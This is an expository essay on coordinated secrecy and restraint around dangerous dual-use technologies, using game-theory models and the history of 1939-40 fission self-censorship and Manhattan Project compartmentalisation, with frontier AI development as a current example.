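# How governments and scientists organise secrecy and restraint around dangerous technologies

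## What is withheld, by whom, and why one holdout matters

Since 1939, scientists, companies and governments have repeatedly tried to slow the development of dangerous technologies or keep them from spreading. They have left results unpublished, classified designs, paused experiments, restricted the sale of materials and signed treaties. Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Nuclear fission can power cities or bombs, and methods for studying a virus can help someone make a more dangerous one. Advanced artificial intelligence is the latest case. As Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The heads of several rival firms soon voiced support.

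One difficulty turns up in nearly all of these efforts. Several parties have to hold back, and any one of them can refuse.

### Secrecy, restraint and coordination

Secrecy means deliberately keeping knowledge from some people while others go on using it. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Lee quotes in *Bok*, says that to keep a secret is to block information from reaching a person "and to do so intentionally". Restraint means forgoing or delaying something one is able to do. Coordination means that several parties each act on the expectation that the others will do their part. Treaties and research pauses often combine the three, but each can occur alone.

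In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption system now known as RSA. GCHQ kept it classified until 1997. This was secrecy without restraint, since Cocks did the work and GCHQ needed nobody else's agreement to withhold it.

A company can practise restraint without secrecy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an example of responsible behaviour that costs a firm revenue, in which a company openly refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition system because it may undermine civil liberties. The company may do this without expecting any competitor to follow.

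Coordination can also promote openness. In February 1996 some 50 scientists and administrators from five countries met in Bermuda and agreed to put raw human DNA sequences on the internet immediately and to seek no patents on them, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. The sequencing itself continued as fast as possible. One aim of the agreement, according to *The Bermuda Triangle*, was to stop the large sequencing centres from gaining a privileged hold on the data.

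People often hope for restraint and get only secrecy. A government that classifies a weapon design may still be building the weapon at full speed.

### What can be withheld, and who can do it

People may withhold a result, such as the finding that a particular change makes a virus deadlier, or a design for building something. They may also withhold a skill. Much skill is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and never fully written down, so its owners can withhold it by declining to teach or to take the job. Materials, such as enriched uranium, and machines, such as the centrifuges that enrich it, can be withheld too. Guards can count materials and machines, and customs officers can stop them at a border, but nobody can do either with an idea. This has become a serious problem in biology, because information is increasingly the main security concern, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018)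 argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, and the existing safeguards suit it poorly.

Training an AI model takes a great deal of expensive machinery, but the result is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has the file can copy. Once a developer releases the weights for download, users can modify the model, run it themselves and pass it on beyond the developer's reach, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. A company can instead keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, where it can still watch for misuse and cut people off.

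Everyone who can withhold these things has limited reach. A scientist can keep a result secret only until someone else finds it. A journal can refuse a paper, and in the early 2000s a group of journals agreed to screen submissions for information prone to misuse, but an author rejected by one journal can try another or post the work online. A company controls only its own products and staff. A state can classify documents, prosecute leakers and block exports, but its laws mostly stop at its borders, so if each country decides under its own law, the most permissive one determines what becomes available to all.

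### The unilateralist's curse

A holdout is a party whose refusal to join can defeat an arrangement that the others accept. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot was one in 1939, when he declined to join colleagues abroad in withholding fission results from publication. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that holdouts would appear even if everyone involved were decent and careful.

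Their argument uses an analogy with auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of an oil field, the highest estimate wins, and it is probably too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. Now suppose that several groups have each made the same dangerous discovery, that publishing it would do more harm than good, and that each group wants only what is best for the world. Each group makes its own estimate of the net benefit of publishing, and these estimates will vary around the true value. The discovery gets out if even one group's estimate is high enough for it to publish, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group.

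The arithmetic is short. Say that each of *N* groups independently has probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish. One group keeps quiet with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 5%, this comes to 14% for 3 groups, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. To keep the overall risk among 50 groups down to 10%, each group could err only about once in 475 such decisions, and few human institutions are that reliable.

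The paper's most everyday example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have done it in the nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, with a dozen or two animals, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

One party's misjudgement can break a secret, and it can also block an agreement on restraint if everyone must consent. For example, if a treaty enters into force only once all signatories ratify it, the most pessimistic signatory decides whether it does.

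Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups can pool their evidence, hold a majority vote, or defer to an institution that decides for all. A group that cannot contact the others can still set itself a stricter standard by asking what it should believe if it turned out to be the only one in favour. Most of these remedies work only if a group notices that others are in the same position, and secrecy makes that harder to notice.

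The 92% figure depends on the formula's assumption that groups err independently, but real groups read the same papers, attend the same conferences and listen to the same eminent people. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, make the corresponding objection to the classic theory of juries. If the errors were perfectly correlated, 50 groups would be no more likely to leak than one, and the figure would fall to 5%. But in that 5% of cases, all 50 would be wrong together, so a majority vote would not help.

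The formula also gives every group the same *p*. If nine cautious groups each have a 1% chance of publishing and one enthusiast has a 50% chance, the chance of publication is 54%, and nearly all of it comes from the enthusiast. Groups can influence each other's decisions too. A laboratory that suspects a rival is about to publish has a reason to publish first, so *p* may rise with the number of competitors. The model also leaves out selfish motives, such as credit, money or national advantage.

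A different objection is that the curse has been good for humanity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who were right to act alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that society already punishes dissent enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among colleagues who had access to them. But they answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that a push towards acting alone can be a real bias even if it is useful in a society that is otherwise too deferential.

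*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes a more useful distinction, based on whether others can catch a mistake later. A chemist with a promising drug molecule should pass it on despite some doubts, because years of testing lie ahead and other people will catch the mistake. The curse applies where no such check exists, as Armstrong says of rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Dangerous discoveries often belong to all three. The defence of mavericks is weakest there, because nobody can recall a published weapon design if the maverick turns out to be wrong.

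### Two games

The curse concerns people who want the same thing but disagree about the facts. Rivals also have to guess what each other will do, even if they agree on the facts. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each hold a dangerous result and must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff, which is how good the outcome is for A with everything counted. B's payoffs mirror A's.

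| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 4 | 1 |
| **A publishes** | 3 in a stag hunt, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

The games differ only in the reward for publishing alone. Suppose A thinks B will withhold with probability *q*. The expected value of withholding for A is then 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*.

If publishing alone is worth 3, the expected value of publishing is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Withholding is better when *q* exceeds one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The outcome is stable if both sides withhold or both publish, because neither side then gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides prefer the outcome in which both withhold, but they can still end up publishing because each may fear that the other will publish out of fear.

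If a laboratory that publishes alone gets 5, publishing is worth 2 + 3*q* and withholding is worth 1 + 3*q*, so publishing is better by one point whatever *q* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both laboratories publish and get 2 each, though each would have got 4 if both had withheld.

Reassurance works in the stag hunt because the players lack only trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people also call such games "assurance" games. An inspection, a public pledge or a long acquaintance can raise *q* above one half, and cooperating is then in each player's own interest. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because even if A is certain that B will keep quiet, A gets 5 by breaking silence and 4 by keeping it.

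So somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 that falls only on a laboratory that publishes alone cuts the 5 to 3 and turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each laboratory must still trust the other to withhold. If the penalty applies to every publication, it also cuts the 2 to 0, and withholding becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Either penalty works only if someone detects the publication or secret work that breaks the agreement.

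Repetition can also encourage cooperation, because a laboratory that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Writing about arms races, Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this makes a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Repetition helps when rivals face a long series of choices, such as how fast to develop each new model. It helps much less with a single secret, because once the secret is out, there are no further choices to make about keeping it.

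Jervis also stressed the importance of the lowest payoff, the 1 that goes to whoever holds back alone. If it rises to 1.5 in the stag hunt, A needs to see only a one-in-three chance that B will withhold in order to withhold too. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Sometimes the parties do not even consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that described what would follow if Britain, Russia or both built a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, but left out the possibility that neither would.

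Cooperation in the stag hunt also gets harder as the number of players grows. Suppose the payoffs are the same as above but, as in the curse, a single publication by anyone spoils the secret for all. If each of the other parties is 95% likely to withhold, withholding is the better choice with thirteen others but the worse choice with fourteen, even though each party is as trustworthy as before.

People usually disagree about which game a real case resembles, and AI shows why. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI development largely meets the conditions under which acceleration by everyone is the only stable outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, where a disaster would end the profits of both, the stable outcome depends on the level of danger. When the danger is low, racing is stable and lasting mutual restraint is not. In a middle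 range either can be stable, as in the stag hunt. When the danger is high, the strategy they call pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives more weight to the prize for arriving first. In that model one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

These models use assumed numbers, but they suggest that the payoffs depend on what each company believes about the danger, which a bare payoff table doesn't show. Two companies that disagree about the risk may be playing different games, and reassurance will then change the behaviour of only one of them.

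### How to judge success

An arrangement can achieve nothing even if everyone follows it. A fair assessment considers how much delay it gained, what harm it avoided, what drawbacks it had, and what would have happened without it. The answers to the first three questions depend on the last. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this last factor "counterfactual possession", meaning how far attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge anyway.

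Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding an AI model delays only those who have no other way to get something comparable. Each additional route shortens the expected wait. Suppose that a hostile group would need an average of four years to develop a capability itself, four years to steal it, or two years to get it from another company's release. If these routes are independent and each has a steady chance of success, their yearly rates add up to ¼ + ¼ + ½ = 1, so the expected wait is one year, half as long as for the quickest route alone.

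Withholding knowledge also delays people who would use it for protection, and it may delay them longer than those who would misuse it, because defenders are less likely to steal it. In Commey's baseline, whose figures are assumptions, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute in about 1.05 years and ordinary defenders in about 1.43. This difference doesn't settle the case for release, because release also arms casual wrongdoers who would never have found a substitute. But a count of the years gained by withholding is incomplete without a breakdown of who was delayed.

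GCHQ's secrecy does not do especially well on this test. The agency kept Cocks's encryption system secret for 24 years, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman publicly described the same system in 1977, so the secrecy kept the idea from the public for about four years. It is hard to say what harm that delay prevented. The drawback is clearer, since Cocks's work had no influence on the development of commercial encryption.

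## Scientists agreeing not to publish: nuclear fission, 1939-1940

GCHQ could keep Cocks's discovery secret by order. The physicists who tried to keep quiet about nuclear fission in 1939 worked for universities in several countries, and nobody could order them to stay silent. They had to persuade one another, which took two attempts.

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into two lighter ones. It releases a great deal of energy and can happen when a neutron, a particle with no electric charge, strikes the nucleus. If each fission releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. A chain reaction held at a steady rate can run a power station, but one that speeds up uncontrollably can cause an explosion. The new neutrons come out fast, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235,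 the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. A reactor that burns natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so the main candidates in 1940 were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in Germany in December 1938. The dangerous question in early 1939 was whether fission releases neutrons and, if so, how many.

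### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that in 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

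When Szilard heard about fission in New York, he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to persuade Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep the subject secret. By Szilard's account in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" When asked why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

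On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was one of the few that could look for neutrons released by fission. Szilard warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but the letter was oddly tentative. He called it "merely a precaution" and said that he and his colleagues had decided nothing, but that he would send a cable if they agreed on steps to prevent publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that every nuclear physics laboratory was probably working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy.

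When no cable came, Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists also knew that fission released neutrons. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March. Fermi's group confirmed the result with a different experiment. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi and pressed him to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay publication.

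Bostrom and colleagues suggest such a vote as a remedy, but this one bound only three people, and Joliot was not among them. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi concluded that no secret was left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would settle whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot "would have to come around", because they would be reading his results while he saw none of theirs. Fermi was unconvinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

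While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends went ahead with a plan. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, cabled it to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual and so keep the credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript, so anyone who joined would lose little.

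Most of the people they approached agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft offered their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had been doing similar experiments, promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined the effort. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that anyone could hide important results from military experts. He agreed anyway, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing.

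### Why Joliot refused

The French answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that an American news agency, Science Service, had reported the Carnegie group's work on 24 February. Szilard cabled back that this work concerned harmless neutrons, which come out seconds after the fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. He added that the group had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot replied that he thought they should publish now.

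Weart pieced together the reasons from the team's later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues expected nuclear power fairly soon but thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all. They found it hard to believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. They might also have trouble raising money to develop nuclear power if they failed to publish first. Even if everyone kept the agreement, manuscripts circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood the importance of fission. A Science Service release of 16 March added to the pressure by wrongly describing the French discovery as a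 confirmation of the Carnegie result, which made it seem that the French team had been beaten to it.

In his own letter to Szilard, dated 19 April, Joliot gave only two reasons, that people outside Szilard's circle were working on the problem and that journals and newspapers had already explained what fission might do. He accepted an agreement in principle, but wrote that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory capable of the work. If that was his real objection, he was in a stag hunt and needed only reassurance that the others would keep quiet too. The worry about money looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because being first to publish would have helped the French raise funds even if everyone else kept quiet. The letter doesn't mention money, but that is weak evidence against the worry, since Joliot would have been unlikely to raise it in a polite letter to a colleague.

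Each laboratory working on the problem was one more that might refuse to withhold its results, but there were fewer of them than Joliot thought. According to Weart, only Columbia was carrying out a comparable experiment when the French did theirs, although both groups believed that everybody was. Weart's count may be slightly too low. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes an early February letter in which Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, mentions that a colleague there was already looking for neutrons.

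Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* because it was submitted before all the Americans had joined. This is probably a garbled memory of the Carnegie affair.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. Szilard recalled that a misunderstanding had contributed to the decision. He had told Maurice Goldhaber of the University of Illinois about the Columbia results in confidence. Rabi, unaware of this, visited Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew the results, and concluded that they had already spread across the country.

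### What the April paper started

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but either figure is high enough to make a chain reaction plausible.

Governments reacted within days. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson raised the alarm, and by 26 April a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgian uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which held a conference on 29 April and decided to collect all the uranium in the country. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, separately wrote to the German War Office about a nuclear explosive. Badash and colleagues note that when war broke out in September, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to the military uses of fission.

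Columbia's papers had appeared a week before the French one, but Columbia released them because Joliot had refused, so if he had agreed, both would have been held back. It is less clear how long the silence could have lasted. A popular American science magazine had linked fission with explosives in February. In June Siegfried Flügge, a physicist in Berlin, published a review calculating that a chain reaction could end in an exceedingly violent explosion. And an early start did not guarantee a lasting programme. By the autumn British uranium research was close to being abandoned, and it revived only in the spring of 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons.

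The French paper clearly brought the official programmes forward, probably by months, in a year when months seemed to matter a great deal.

### Breit's committee

Szilard wrote to Joliot in July 1939 that the "really dangerous questions" had not yet come up, and that it might still be possible to build "a sort of second line of defense". After war began in September, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, which partly achieved what Szilard wanted. Physicists in the neutral United States and Soviet Union continued to publish.

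In America Szilard tried to hold back papers one at a time. In February 1940 he finished a detailed analysis of a reactor made of uranium and graphite, and in his covering letter (1940) he asked Tate not to print it until Tate received a telegram from him. With Albert Einstein's help, he also let the White House know that he would publish it unless the government took an interest. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back a doctoral thesis already in proof. Silence harms a young scientist more than a famous one, so Szilard proposed a fund to top up the salaries of those who kept quiet. The government's uranium committee did nothing about this, and at its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

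In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who in 1939 had decided in favour of publishing, asked Fermi to withhold the figure, and Fermi did.

Two papers from the following weeks show how much secrecy depended on luck. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard an article on uranium-238, the common form of the metal, which does not fission readily. Turner argued that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element that would fission readily. This element was plutonium. Weart calls the article a prescription for the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the *Physical Review*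 to delay publication. Then on 15 June the same journal published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step Turner predicted. They had not connected their work with fission, so it did not occur to them to ask anyone whether to publish it. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

Papers like McMillan and Abelson's will get through if authors must spot the danger themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun to set up a better system. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its research council he proposed a committee to control publication. Smyth dates the meeting to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June. Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975) records that some of those present were sceptical, but the council created a general committee for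 work of military interest, with a subcommittee on uranium under Breit.

Breit wrote to the editors of American journals, who agreed to send him any doubtful paper on fission before printing it. He posted copies to the other members of the subcommittee, collected their opinions and told the editor the result. The subcommittee approved papers it considered harmless and withheld sensitive ones, which it circulated only among a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. No law required this arrangement. Breit recalled that Szilard was left off the list of people consulted because of prejudice against him.

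Smyth judged the arrangement very successful, and it was still nominally in force in June 1945. But it was easier to maintain because most American physicists soon moved into war work and almost stopped submitting papers. Physicists did get the credit they had been promised. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how Tate sent 18 withheld papers and letters to be printed in March 1946. They included two letters from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium, work for which two of the authors, Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

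The committee's success owed more to the war than to its design, since the 1939 plan had also protected priority and had the main editors' support. Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then overrunning France. The request also came from the National Academy this time, whereas Szilard had been writing from a hotel.

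Breit also needed far fewer people to agree. The 1939 plan had depended on journals and laboratories in four countries. By June 1940 the war had silenced the French, the British and the Germans, so American consent was almost enough, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. Joliot's condition that an agreement cover every laboratory capable of the work was now nearly met. The main exception was the Soviet Union, where physicists could notice that papers had suddenly stopped appearing.

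### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

Weart makes the boldest claim for the secrecy campaign when he suggests that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists later decided, wrongly, that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the German measurement in January 1941. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reconstructed it and compared it with the American ones. The table gives absorption in millibarns, which measure how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron, so lower is better. The corrected figures allow for an error made by physicists in both countries, who used too low a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons.

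| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 (Bothe), 3.0 then 4.9 (Americans) | 3.2 |

A colleague of Bothe's had calculated that a reactor could work only if the carbon's neutron absorption cross-section was less than about 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's graphite was over the limit. To find out how much of the absorption was due to impurities, he burned a sample and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 millibarns. He attributed the rest to carbon itself and concluded that even the best graphite would hardly be good enough for a reactor.

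The actual cause was boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Some of it escapes when graphite burns, so the ash test did not detect it. Fermi had run the same test two weeks earlier and been puzzled by the same shortfall. Szilard guessed that the boron was evaporating.

If Columbia had published its absorption figure of 3.0 in 1940, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his sample. The figure was probably too low, since Fermi's method underestimated absorption and a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. But it matched the prediction of Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, and publishing it might have kept Bothe from ruling out graphite.

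But the Germans found the boron anyway. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, measured it in the same graphite in April 1941. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged that Bothe's sample had contained boron, but still ruled out carbon because it judged that making it purer was practically impossible. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and had the authority to commandeer a manufacturer's production. German graphite makers had lost their supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and the German steel industry was very short of coke of any kind.

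So the secret probably prolonged a wrong diagnosis by less than a year, and the correct diagnosis did not change the decision. An earlier hint might have prompted an earlier search for pure materials, but Park and colleagues give little reason to think the search would have succeeded. The silence may also have misled friendly scientists. The French and then the British concentrated on heavy water, and Weart thinks the Columbia result could have led them to a different approach too.

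Other historians give reasons for the German failure other than missing information. The German army controlled much of the work. Walker (2014), in *Eine Waffenschmiede*, describes how it took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics at the start of the war and installed its own physicist, Kurt Diebner. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, summarise Walker's view that a wonder weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning. Once the war turned, the army needed quick results and withdrew. Popp and colleagues dispute Walker's belief that the scientists did their best, and argue that a German bomb programme never began. Nobody disputes that the uranium project was poorly funded. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on it and about 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

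If any withheld paper could have mattered, it is more likely to be Turner's than the one giving the carbon figure. Popp and colleagues think that Germany could never have afforded a uranium bomb, but that there was a small chance it might have built a few plutonium bombs if an all-out effort had started by about mid-1940, just when Turner agreed to delay publication. But McMillan and Abelson had already published the first step towards plutonium, and no German authority was going to fund such an effort.

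### What Szilard achieved

Katja Grace wrote *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI and commissioned the work. The study credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print. It concludes that he probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems about right, and if Park and colleagues are correct about graphite, the best-known argument for a larger effect is weak.

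Szilard's influence on American secrecy is easier to trace. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the self-censorship campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, more important than the letter he drafted for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. The campaign got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Between 1939 and 1943, control passed gradually from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials and finally to the army. The people who set up the early arrangements expected them to be temporary.

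In the spring of 1940 Lyman Briggs, chairman of the uranium committee, was planning a meeting on the research that Szilard and Fermi had started. He intended to leave both men out because the matter was secret.

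## Secrecy inside a government project: the Manhattan Project

Compartmentalisation means giving each worker only the information their task requires. Briggs applied this idea when he tried to keep Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own research, and it soon governed the whole American project. The government's new defence research committee adopted it in June 1940, and the army extended it to almost everything after taking over in 1942. General Leslie Groves became head of the project, now known as the Manhattan Project, in September of that year.

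The physicists of 1939 needed one another's consent to keep a secret. Groves could enforce secrecy with mail censors, undercover agents and the Espionage Act, but he had far more people to keep quiet. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, counted them from the project's personnel records. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, and construction at Hanford, in Washington State, had an average monthly turnover of 20%. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. Most of them had left before the war ended, but hardly any knew what the project was for, which limited what they could reveal.

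### How the compartments worked

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". The project spread its work across the country. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium, and a much smaller laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum.

*Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how managers divided workers into small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. They also split up the plants' blueprints so that no one person could see much of the design, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

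Employees also needed security clearances, but Groves would overlook a bad report on someone he needed. In June 1943 an army investigator concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves ordered his clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

British scientists who arrived in late 1942 found the Americans using compartmentalisation as an excuse to tell them nothing. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. Under it, British and American scientists working on the same part of the problem would share information fully, but access to information about the large production plants would be arranged case by case. Neither country could tell anyone else about the project, or use the bomb against a third country, without the other's consent. A team of British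 scientists then joined the American work.

The Office of Censorship, a wartime agency, relied on editors' voluntary cooperation to keep the subject out of the newspapers. In June 1943 it asked every editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy, uranium or several other elements. Groves had feared that such a request might do more harm than good, and it did show every newsroom in America which words mattered. The censors also persuaded him to let newspapers near Hanford and Oak Ridge print some local news, because a complete blackout would attract more attention. Some sensitive information was still published. In late 1943 several Tennessee papers quoted an official who said that a plant in the state was making "a weapon that possibly might be the one to end the war". The Office of Censorship got the story withdrawn before it spread far.

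Congress was harder to keep uninformed because it controlled the money. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending the budget before a committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. The early money therefore came from Roosevelt's discretionary funds. By 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to hide from everyone, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders and four senators. These legislators promised to get the money approved without telling other members what it was for.

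### Did secrecy slow the work?

Los Alamos was a partial exception to this. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists from different parts of the laboratory could hear about the whole problem and suggest solutions. But this openness applied only within the laboratory. An agreement of June 1943 between Los Alamos and the project's laboratory in Chicago listed the information the two could exchange and named the people who could exchange it. It ruled out any exchange about weapons, production reactors or timetables.

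Many scientists hated the restrictions. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that America could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He believed that American physicists had collectively known enough to see that they could produce uranium-235 in bomb-sized quantities, but that nobody had realised this because the knowledge was split between compartments.

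The best evidence for Szilard's complaint comes from before Groves's time. In July 1941, the British MAUD report concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Briggs received a copy and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to America to find out why nobody had responded. Secrecy clearly kept a vital result from the people who could use it, though this episode doesn't establish a delay of eighteen months.

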